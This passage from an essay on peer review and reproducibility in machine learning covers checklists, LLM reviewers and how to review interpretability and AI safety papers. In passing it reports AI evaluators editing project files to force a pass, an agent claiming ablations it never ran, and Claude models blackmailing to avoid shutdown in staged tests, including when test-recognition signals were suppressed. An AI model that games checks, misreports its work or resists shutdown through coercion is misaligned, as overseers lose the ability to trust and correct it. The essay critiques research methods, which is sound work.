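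*Author-in-the-loop Agentic Reproducibility Auditing for a Machine Learning Conference* (Dong, Zhang and Zheng, 2026) describes the closest thing to an audit of truthfulness, which took place at STAI-X 2026, a smaller conference. For each experimental table or figure, authors stated which command would reproduce it, what output to expect, and how much of the result the code covered. An AI agent then spent up to 30 minutes trying to reproduce it. A second agent checked the first agent's findings, and human reviewers decided which complaints to send to the authors.

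The agents examined 133 results from 36 papers, and the reviewers raised 20 issues with ten of the papers. Nine of the issues concerned one paper, whose authors admitted that several scripts their checklist listed as available were missing. All ten teams changed their code, and the reviewers eventually closed every issue. This is one clear case of false answers in 36 papers, but there may have been more, because fully reproducing 68 of the results would have exceeded the available time or resources.

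Dong and colleagues also repeated the audit of those ten papers with completed and blank checklists, three times each. The agent called for action by the authors in 84 of 117 assessments when the checklists were blank, and in 68 when they were completed. Some apparent faults were limitations that the authors had already explained. But the answers could also mislead the agent. One team's checklist gave instructions for assembling a table from saved results, and in all three runs the agent followed them and checked nothing further. In a run with a blank checklist, it traced the numbers back and found that the code for generating the data used a different threshold from the one in the paper.

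### Whether forms help reviewers agree

In 2021 the NeurIPS programme chairs sent a random tenth of submissions to two separate committees. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023) report in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* that the committees disagreed about whether to accept 203 of 882 papers, or 23%. If they had decided at random with the same acceptance rate, they would have disagreed on about 35%. One committee rejected about half (50.6%) of the papers that the other accepted.

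The experiment measured decisions, and both committees had the same checklist, so it can't show whether the checklist helped. In 2014, when NeurIPS had no such checklist, it ran a similar experiment on 166 papers, and the committees disagreed on 25.9% of them. This allows only a rough comparison, because with so few papers the difference between the two years could easily be chance, and the conference had grown more than fivefold in between. If the checklist did make decisions more consistent, the effect was too small for this comparison to detect.

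Reviewers in 2021 also had to decide whether to flag a paper for ethics review. One committee flagged 23 of the duplicated papers and the other flagged 22, but only three papers were on both lists, so reducing a judgement to yes or no doesn't make reviewers agree on it.

Better evidence on forms for reviewers comes from the publisher Elsevier, which in 2022 gave reviewers at 220 journals nine questions to answer. Malički and Mehmani (2024), in *Structured peer review*, analysed 214 reports on 107 manuscripts from 23 of the journals. Two reviewers of the same manuscript made the same recommendation 41% of the time, up from 31% at those journals in 2019 to 2021. The form also broadened the reviews. About half of the reviewers also attached a traditional report, which typically covered only four of the nine topics. But this wasn't a randomized trial, and other things may have changed between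 the two periods.

The reviewers agreed at least partly about structure and flow for 72% of manuscripts, about whether the authors had stated their limitations clearly for 67%, and about whether the methods were replicable for 60%. Agreement was lowest on some of the questions most important to correctness, at 53% for whether the data supported the conclusions, which is close to Distill's first question, and 52% for the statistics.

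Wielinga's thesis shows how much the wording of a question can matter. Five annotators filled in the NeurIPS checklist for about 80 papers accepted in 2024, with some papers given to more than one annotator. They agreed almost perfectly on the claims item, but less well on error bars and effects on society. The sample is small, and nearly every accepted paper may deserve a "yes" on claims. Still, people can agree much more easily on whether an abstract matches its paper than on whether the evidence supports the paper's conclusions.

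### Language models as checkers and reviewers

In 2024 NeurIPS tested whether a language model could check authors' checklist answers before they submitted their papers. *Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant for Scientific Papers* (Goldberg, Ullah and colleagues, 2024) describes the test, in which volunteers had access to an assistant, built on OpenAI's GPT-4, that compared each answer with the text of the paper. Authors submitted 234 papers to the assistant. According to a later summary for the Peer Review Congress, 46 of 65 surveyed authors found it useful, fewer than the 59 who had expected to. In 39 of the 40 cases where authors submitted a paper to the assistant a second time, they had changed their answers.

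Those authors had chosen to take part, and few answered the survey afterwards. Of the 52 who wrote comments, 20 complained that the assistant was inaccurate and 14 that it was too strict. Goldberg and colleagues also found that they could get better ratings by having a model rewrite the justifications without changing the paper. NeurIPS concluded that the assistant could help authors but probably shouldn't replace human review.

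A newer model than GPT-4 had a similar weakness. In *Analysis of Results in the ML Research Field*, Opritoiu (2026) planted false checklist answers in papers and asked Google's Gemini 3.0 Flash to verify them. In eight of ten papers with a false claim about a code link, the model took its evidence from the checklist instead of the main text. It kept consulting the checklist despite an explicit warning, and stopped only when the checklist was removed. The test was small and the model couldn't open links. Human reviewers can take a similar precaution by reading the paper before the checklist answers.

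Models do better when they review the science itself. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) had 45 scientists rate 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. The scientists judged whether each criticism was correct, important and supported by enough evidence. On the three combined, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 60.0%, against 48.2% for the highest-rated human reviewer of each paper. The three models tested made more incorrect criticisms than that reviewer, but their correct ones were more often important and well evidenced. About a quarter of the models' criticisms were ones no human had raised.

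The comparison somewhat favours the models because each could make at most five criticisms per paper, while human reviewers averaged nearly nine, and a longer list will usually include more minor points. The papers came from the physical, biological and health sciences, so the result may not hold for machine learning. The models also had 16 recurring weaknesses, such as poor knowledge of a subfield's methods and a tendency to exaggerate small problems. But companies have since released stronger models.

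Kim and colleagues also found that criticisms from two AI reviewers overlapped by 21%, compared with 3% for two humans. Three models given the same form would therefore probably answer more consistently than three people, but partly because the models notice and miss the same things. Human reviewers of one paper mostly raise different problems, which lowers their agreement but helps find errors. For 2026, NeurIPS planned an experiment in which every reviewer could use a supplied language model on some papers and none on the others.

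## Applying the questions to interpretability and AI safety papers

Distill's question about support for claims is hardest to answer when a paper claims to have found the cause of a model's behaviour. Mechanistic interpretability papers often claim this, usually by naming a "circuit", a small set of internal components that is supposed to produce the behaviour. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) divides the work into taking the network apart, proposing what each part does, and testing the proposal. Reviewers should spend most of their time on the testing.

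### Why disabling a component proves little

Suppose a language model reads "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" and continues with "Mary". A researcher disables one component, the model stops naming Mary, and the researcher concludes that this component picks out the right name. It may do that, or it may supply something that all the later components need, without having any role in choosing the name. Disabling it may also have put the network into a state that never occurs in normal use. If the model still names Mary, that doesn't rule out the component's involvement, because another component may have compensated for its loss.

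One useful control is to check whether disabling a proposed circuit has a larger effect than disabling random components. *The Story is Not the Science* (Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI research agent that claimed to have found the circuit a model uses for unanswerable questions. Disabling that circuit had only 0.73 times the effect of disabling random components.

Activation patching is a more careful method. The researcher runs the model on an altered prompt *x*′, perhaps one with different names, but replaces the activity of component *k* with its activity on the original prompt. The score is

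Δ(*k*) = *F*(*M*<sub>*k*</sub>(*x*′)) − *F*(*M*(*x*′)),

where *M* is the model, *M*<sub>*k*</sub> is the patched model, and *F* measures the behaviour, for example how strongly the model prefers "Mary" to "John". A large Δ means that patching this component restores much of the original behaviour. But the effect may travel along a route that the model doesn't normally use. The choice of *F* matters too. According to Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, switching between a model's raw scores and its probabilities can change which components look most important.

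### Identification assumptions

A researcher who reads such a result as showing a cause must make identification assumptions. Lin and Liu (2026) argue in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* that authors should list these assumptions, as researchers in causal inference conventionally do. Their main example is a 2023 paper in which Kevin Wang and colleagues identified a circuit in GPT-2 small, an early language model, for completing sentences like the one about Mary. A reader who accepts that this circuit is the cause must assume that it includes every route by which the model finds the name, that patching doesn't activate other routes, and that the difference between the two names' scores captures the behaviour.

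Lin and Liu examined ten papers from four branches of the field and found that none had a section on identification assumptions. The papers tended to present a validation measure as if it established the cause. The table shows what each common measure does not establish.

| Method | Evidence usually offered | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Activation patching | Patching a component changes the output | Whether the model normally uses that route, and whether it has others |
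| Sparse autoencoders, which divide a model's activity into "features" | Turning up a feature changes the behaviour | Whether the feature is a basic unit or just one way of dividing up the activity |
| Causal abstraction, which matches parts of a network to the steps of a simpler algorithm | A high matching score | Whether the match is real or a product of the search for one |
| Probing, which trains a small classifier to read a concept from a model's activity | The effect of disabling what the probe found | Whether no effect means that the concept is absent or that it is spread across the network |

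Lin and Liu also reported a larger audit, in which two people coded 30 papers, which is why some accounts mention 30 papers instead of ten. The coders again found no assumptions sections. They judged that 19 to 26 of the papers substituted validation for identification, depending on how disagreements were settled. By the stricter count, all six papers on sparse autoencoders did so, but only two of the seven did on patching, a method whose failures researchers have written about more.

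The larger audit is weaker evidence than it seems. The coders read only abstracts, which rarely mention a paper's sections, so they would probably have found no assumptions sections even if every paper had one. They also agreed poorly on that item, scoring 0.26 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The ten-paper audit is better evidence, but Lin and Liu chose those papers deliberately and only one person coded them, so it shows that the gap exists in each branch but not how common it is. Lin and Liu are also unfair to Wang and colleagues, criticizing them for never addressing a problem that other researchers raised in a 2024 paper.

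Their proposal is still good. Authors would state in the abstract whether they are making a causal claim and name the strategy that supports it. They would then number their assumptions, test each one or say what finding would count against it, and explain how the conclusions would change if that assumption failed. This would give Distill's reviewers something definite to check when they assess support for claims and falsification.

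Lin and Liu answer the objection that interpretability is engineering by exempting papers that avoid causal language. The more serious worry is that authors would write an assumptions section as carelessly as many already fill in checklists. Lin and Liu would tell reviewers to distinguish real assumptions from perfunctory ones, but a reviewer who can do that may not need the section. The section would mostly help reviewers from outside the field, who don't know which assumptions a method requires.

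### When two papers disagree

Even a careful review of one paper can miss a problem that shows up only when it is compared with another. Lan and colleagues describe two peer-reviewed studies of small networks trained on group operations, such as working out the result of one shuffle followed by another. The studies, by Bilal Chughtai and colleagues in 2023 and Dashiell Stander and colleagues in 2024, gave contradictory accounts of how the networks performed these operations. In 2025 a third paper showed that both accounts were partly right, but that the studies' methods had made their results impossible to compare directly.

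Distill's question about relevant work can be extended to cover competing explanations. When an earlier paper explains the same behaviour differently, the authors should, as well as citing it, apply both explanations to the same model, with the same measure, and report where they differ.

Lan and colleagues propose "continuous reviewing" on a platform where researchers would post replications, failed experiments and criticisms too small for a paper. The community would turn the lessons into guidelines. Software would trace which claims depend on which evidence, and could warn readers when an assumption turned out to be false. Much of this knowledge is now scattered across forum posts, chat servers and private messages.

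The platform is untested, and it needs many active users, which Lan and colleagues acknowledge they don't yet have. They hope public portfolios of reviews will attract them. Distill's experience isn't encouraging, since most later comments on one of its best-known articles were about spelling. The group-operations case also partly weakens the case for the proposal, because a third team resolved that conflict in an ordinary paper. But the paper didn't appear until 2025, and few disagreements get a third team's attention.

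### Running the code

Bai and colleagues checked replication more directly with MechEvalAgent, an AI evaluator they built. It compares a project's claims with its code, runs the code, and repeats the experiment without seeing the report. It also tests whether the findings apply to another model, new data or a related task. They used it on 30 interpretability projects, ten written by humans and twenty by AI agents.

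More than 90% of the projects had at least one reproducibility failure, and 80% had a coherence failure, such as a conclusion the results didn't support. The evaluator agreed with human experts on more than 80% of judgements. It caught 67 of the 87 failures they found and flagged 51 more. When it couldn't run the code, or could read only the report, agreement fell to about 45% on average. The experts took 2.2 hours per project, while the evaluator usually took under 30 minutes on the agents' projects and about an hour on the human ones.

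Some of the failures would be almost impossible to find by reading the report. In one project, an agent reported a correlation of 0.66, but the evaluator got 0.72. The agent had used only the first 20 examples without saying so. The evaluator's number supported the agent's claim more strongly, which suggests carelessness rather than cheating. In a human-written project, code was missing for two experiments that the paper reported. *MechEvalAgent* (Bai, Holtzman and Tan, 2025), an earlier summary of the work, also describes an agent that claimed to have run ablation studies, which disable components, when its code showed otherwise.

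The failure rates are weak evidence about published papers. Two-thirds of the projects came from AI agents, one failed run out of three counted as a failure, and many of the faults were missing packages or similar problems that may not affect the conclusions. Three of the study's authors served as the human experts, with only one assigned to each project, so the study doesn't measure how well people would have agreed with each other. Early versions of the evaluator sometimes edited a project's files to justify a pass, but stricter instructions nearly stopped this.

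Even a perfect evaluator would leave the reviewer to check the identification assumptions, since a badly designed experiment can run flawlessly.

### Closed models, withheld details and readers in government

Much safety research concerns models whose weights a company keeps private, so outsiders can't rerun it. They can still try the method on an open-weight model, which anyone can download. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and three other organisations, did this with circuit tracing, Anthropic's technique for following a model's computation step by step. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* describes a test where researchers already knew the mechanism. Such work can show that a method is sound but can't confirm a particular finding about Claude, Anthropic's model, so reviewers should score the method and the finding separately.

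Companies also withhold details that people could misuse. Olah explained in a forum comment that Anthropic decided on releases case by case, weighing the benefit to safety against the risk of speeding up AI capabilities, with a formal review for difficult cases. He thought it would be irresponsible to discuss in detail what the company considered safe to publish. This policy is reasonable, but readers can't tell whether a detail was withheld because it was dangerous or because it was inconvenient. Authors could at least state what kind of information they left out and whether anyone outside the organisation has seen it. Having a trusted outside tester might then satisfy NeurIPS's minimum requirement of "some path" to verification.

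Distill's requirement that a lay person understand the limitations also matters more here, because some of the intended readers work in government. Willison (2026) quotes a member of Anthropic's alignment team on the company's best-known safety test, in which models could blackmail someone to avoid being shut down. The team member said the point was "to have something to describe to policymakers", with results vivid enough to make the risk feel real. Vivid examples are acceptable, but an official who remembers that an AI blackmailed an engineer, and not that researchers staged the situation to elicit blackmail, has been misled even if every statement in the paper was true. A reviewer should check that the summary makes the staging clear, since it may be all that an official reads.

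### Who reviews self-published work

Anthropic's interpretability researchers publish on their own site, Transformer Circuits. Anthropic explained on the site's front page that they would previously have submitted to Distill, but were making websites instead because the journal was on hiatus. Some posts are full papers and others are brief notes. In *Circuits Updates* (2026), Anthropic asks readers to treat the results like a colleague's remarks at a lab meeting "rather than a mature paper". It similarly describes its Alignment Science Blog as a place for research notes and early findings that may not warrant a full publication.

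A reviewer should respect these labels, as Distill did with labelled conjecture. But the label should match how people use the result. If a company bases its safety training on an "early finding", that finding needs more scrutiny than a remark at a lab meeting.

Anthropic has sought outside review for its most ambitious papers. Its *A global workspace in language models* (2026) summarizes a paper on the "J-space", a set of internal patterns, each linked to a word, that Claude seems to use for unspoken reasoning. Anthropic released code and published commentaries by invited experts. In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, the neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, with colleagues, wrote that the paper changed partly in response to their queries. For instance, they had doubted that a space holding about 25 concepts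 was much like human working memory, and further analysis suggested that it held only about six separate ideas. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind independently replicated some of the findings on an open-weight model.

This is better than many journal reviews, and readers can see the criticisms. But Anthropic chose the commentators and would have been free to publish whatever they wrote. Dehaene and Naccache, who called the work a landmark, also helped develop the theory of consciousness that inspired the paper, so they had a reason to welcome a result that seemed to support it.

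*Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR), which accepts submissions all year, is an alternative in which authors don't make the final decision. Its reviewers judge whether accurate, convincing and clear evidence supports the claims, and whether some of the journal's readers would be interested. Papers don't need to be especially novel or important. The evidence criterion is close to Distill's first question. Authors can often meet it by narrowing a claim, which suits replications and modest safety results. But TMLR's reviewers can't retrain a closed model either, and its criteria don't include a separate score for candour.

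### An example: "Teaching Claude Why"

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's attempts to stop Claude from misbehaving in staged dilemmas. In one of them, a model handles a company's email, which shows that an executive plans to shut the model down and is having an affair. Although the paper is a post on the Alignment Science Blog, it deserves a full review because Anthropic has used its techniques on every production model since Claude Opus 4.5.

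The researchers first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts of similar dilemmas in which the assistant behaved well. Misbehaviour, averaged over three tests, fell only from 22% to 15%. When the responses also included ethical reasoning, misbehaviour fell to about 3%, and to about 1% with nearly three times as much data. The researchers then used conversations unlike the tests, in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives advice. Three million tokens (pieces of words) of this data worked as well as 85 million tokens of the test-like data.

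Training on cases similar to the test cases improved the test scores but didn't reduce misbehaviour on separate automated audits. The model trained on advice did best overall on an older version of those audits. The following scores are again the writer's own.

The post scores 3 on support for claims. The separate audits are well designed and support the warning that training on test-like cases can hide a problem without solving it. The evidence is weaker for the title's claim that teaching reasons works better than teaching behaviour alone. The researchers gave the model extra instructions, such as to be transparent and defer to humans, to get responses with more ethical reasoning. These instructions may have changed what the responses recommended as well as the reasons they gave. The advice data differed from the test-like data in topic, format and method of production. The researchers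 had also rewritten its responses to fit Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how the model should behave, and without that rewriting the misbehaviour rate was 19%. The quality of the responses clearly matters, but the experiments don't isolate the effect of the reasons. The opening summary also gives the result of the advice training as zero, while the later figures imply about 1%. A reviewer should ask for a correction under the first item of the NeurIPS checklist.

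It scores 3 on limitations. Kutasov and colleagues say that a 0% rate on their tests doesn't guarantee safety, that they don't fully understand why some methods work, and that other companies might get different results. This discussion is specific and frank, and would easily satisfy NeurIPS's limitations item. But it omits the possibility that a model behaves well because it recognizes the test. Two months later, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had been trained on the test-like data, never attempted blackmail in the staged scenario. When researchers switched off the internal patterns associated with noticing a test, it sometimes did. This experiment too disabled components of the model, and may have disrupted more than its recognition of tests. Still, test recognition is a serious rival explanation for a low score, and Anthropic had been working on the problem since at least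 January.

It scores 2 for replication and falsification. The post describes how to produce the advice data and prints the extra instructions, so another laboratory could try the method on its own model and might well find that it fails. Nobody outside Anthropic can repeat the original experiment, because the base model is private. The authors warn that undocumented details may matter, which makes a failed replication hard to interpret. This much disclosure might barely qualify as a path to verification under NeurIPS's rules. The main text mentions error bars without explaining what variation they capture, an explanation the checklist would have prompted.

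The post scores 3 for relevant work. It is a case study with a clear scope, but it discusses few other papers, mostly by Anthropic's own researchers, so a reader doesn't learn whether anyone elsewhere has found the opposite.

The paper scores 4 for honesty and hygiene. Kutasov and colleagues report that the obvious remedy barely worked, and name the two commercial models that Anthropic had trained on the test-like data, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5. But they tried many versions of their data and used the same tests to compare them. The 3% result, for instance, came from the best of eight sets of extra instructions. Although the tests were separate from the training data, they influenced the researchers' choices, and picking the best of many attempts tends to make a result look better than it should. An answer to NeurIPS's question about computing for preliminary experiments might have shown how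 many attempts there were. The separate audits reduce this worry, although Anthropic describes such audits as only proxies for real-world misbehaviour.

### Further questions for reviewers

A reviewer of an interpretability or safety paper can add these questions to Distill's five:

- Would disabling random components do as much damage? For the circuit that supposedly handled unanswerable questions, it did more.
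- What must a reader assume before the result shows a cause, and which of those assumptions did the authors test? None of Lin and Liu's ten papers had a section on this.
- If another paper explains the behaviour differently, have the authors compared the two explanations on the same model with the same measure? The two group-operations studies couldn't be compared directly.
- Does the code run the experiment in the report, on all the data? One agent quietly used 20 examples.
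- Did a model improve only on tests that resemble its training? Claude did when Anthropic trained it on staged dilemmas.
- Could the model have recognized the test? Sonnet 4.5 sometimes threatened blackmail once researchers suppressed the signs that it had.
- How many versions did the authors try, and did they choose among them using the test they report? The 3% figure was the best of eight.
- What did the authors withhold, and has anyone they didn't choose checked it? Anthropic selected the commentators on its J-space paper.
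- Would an official who read only the summary know that the researchers had staged the situation?
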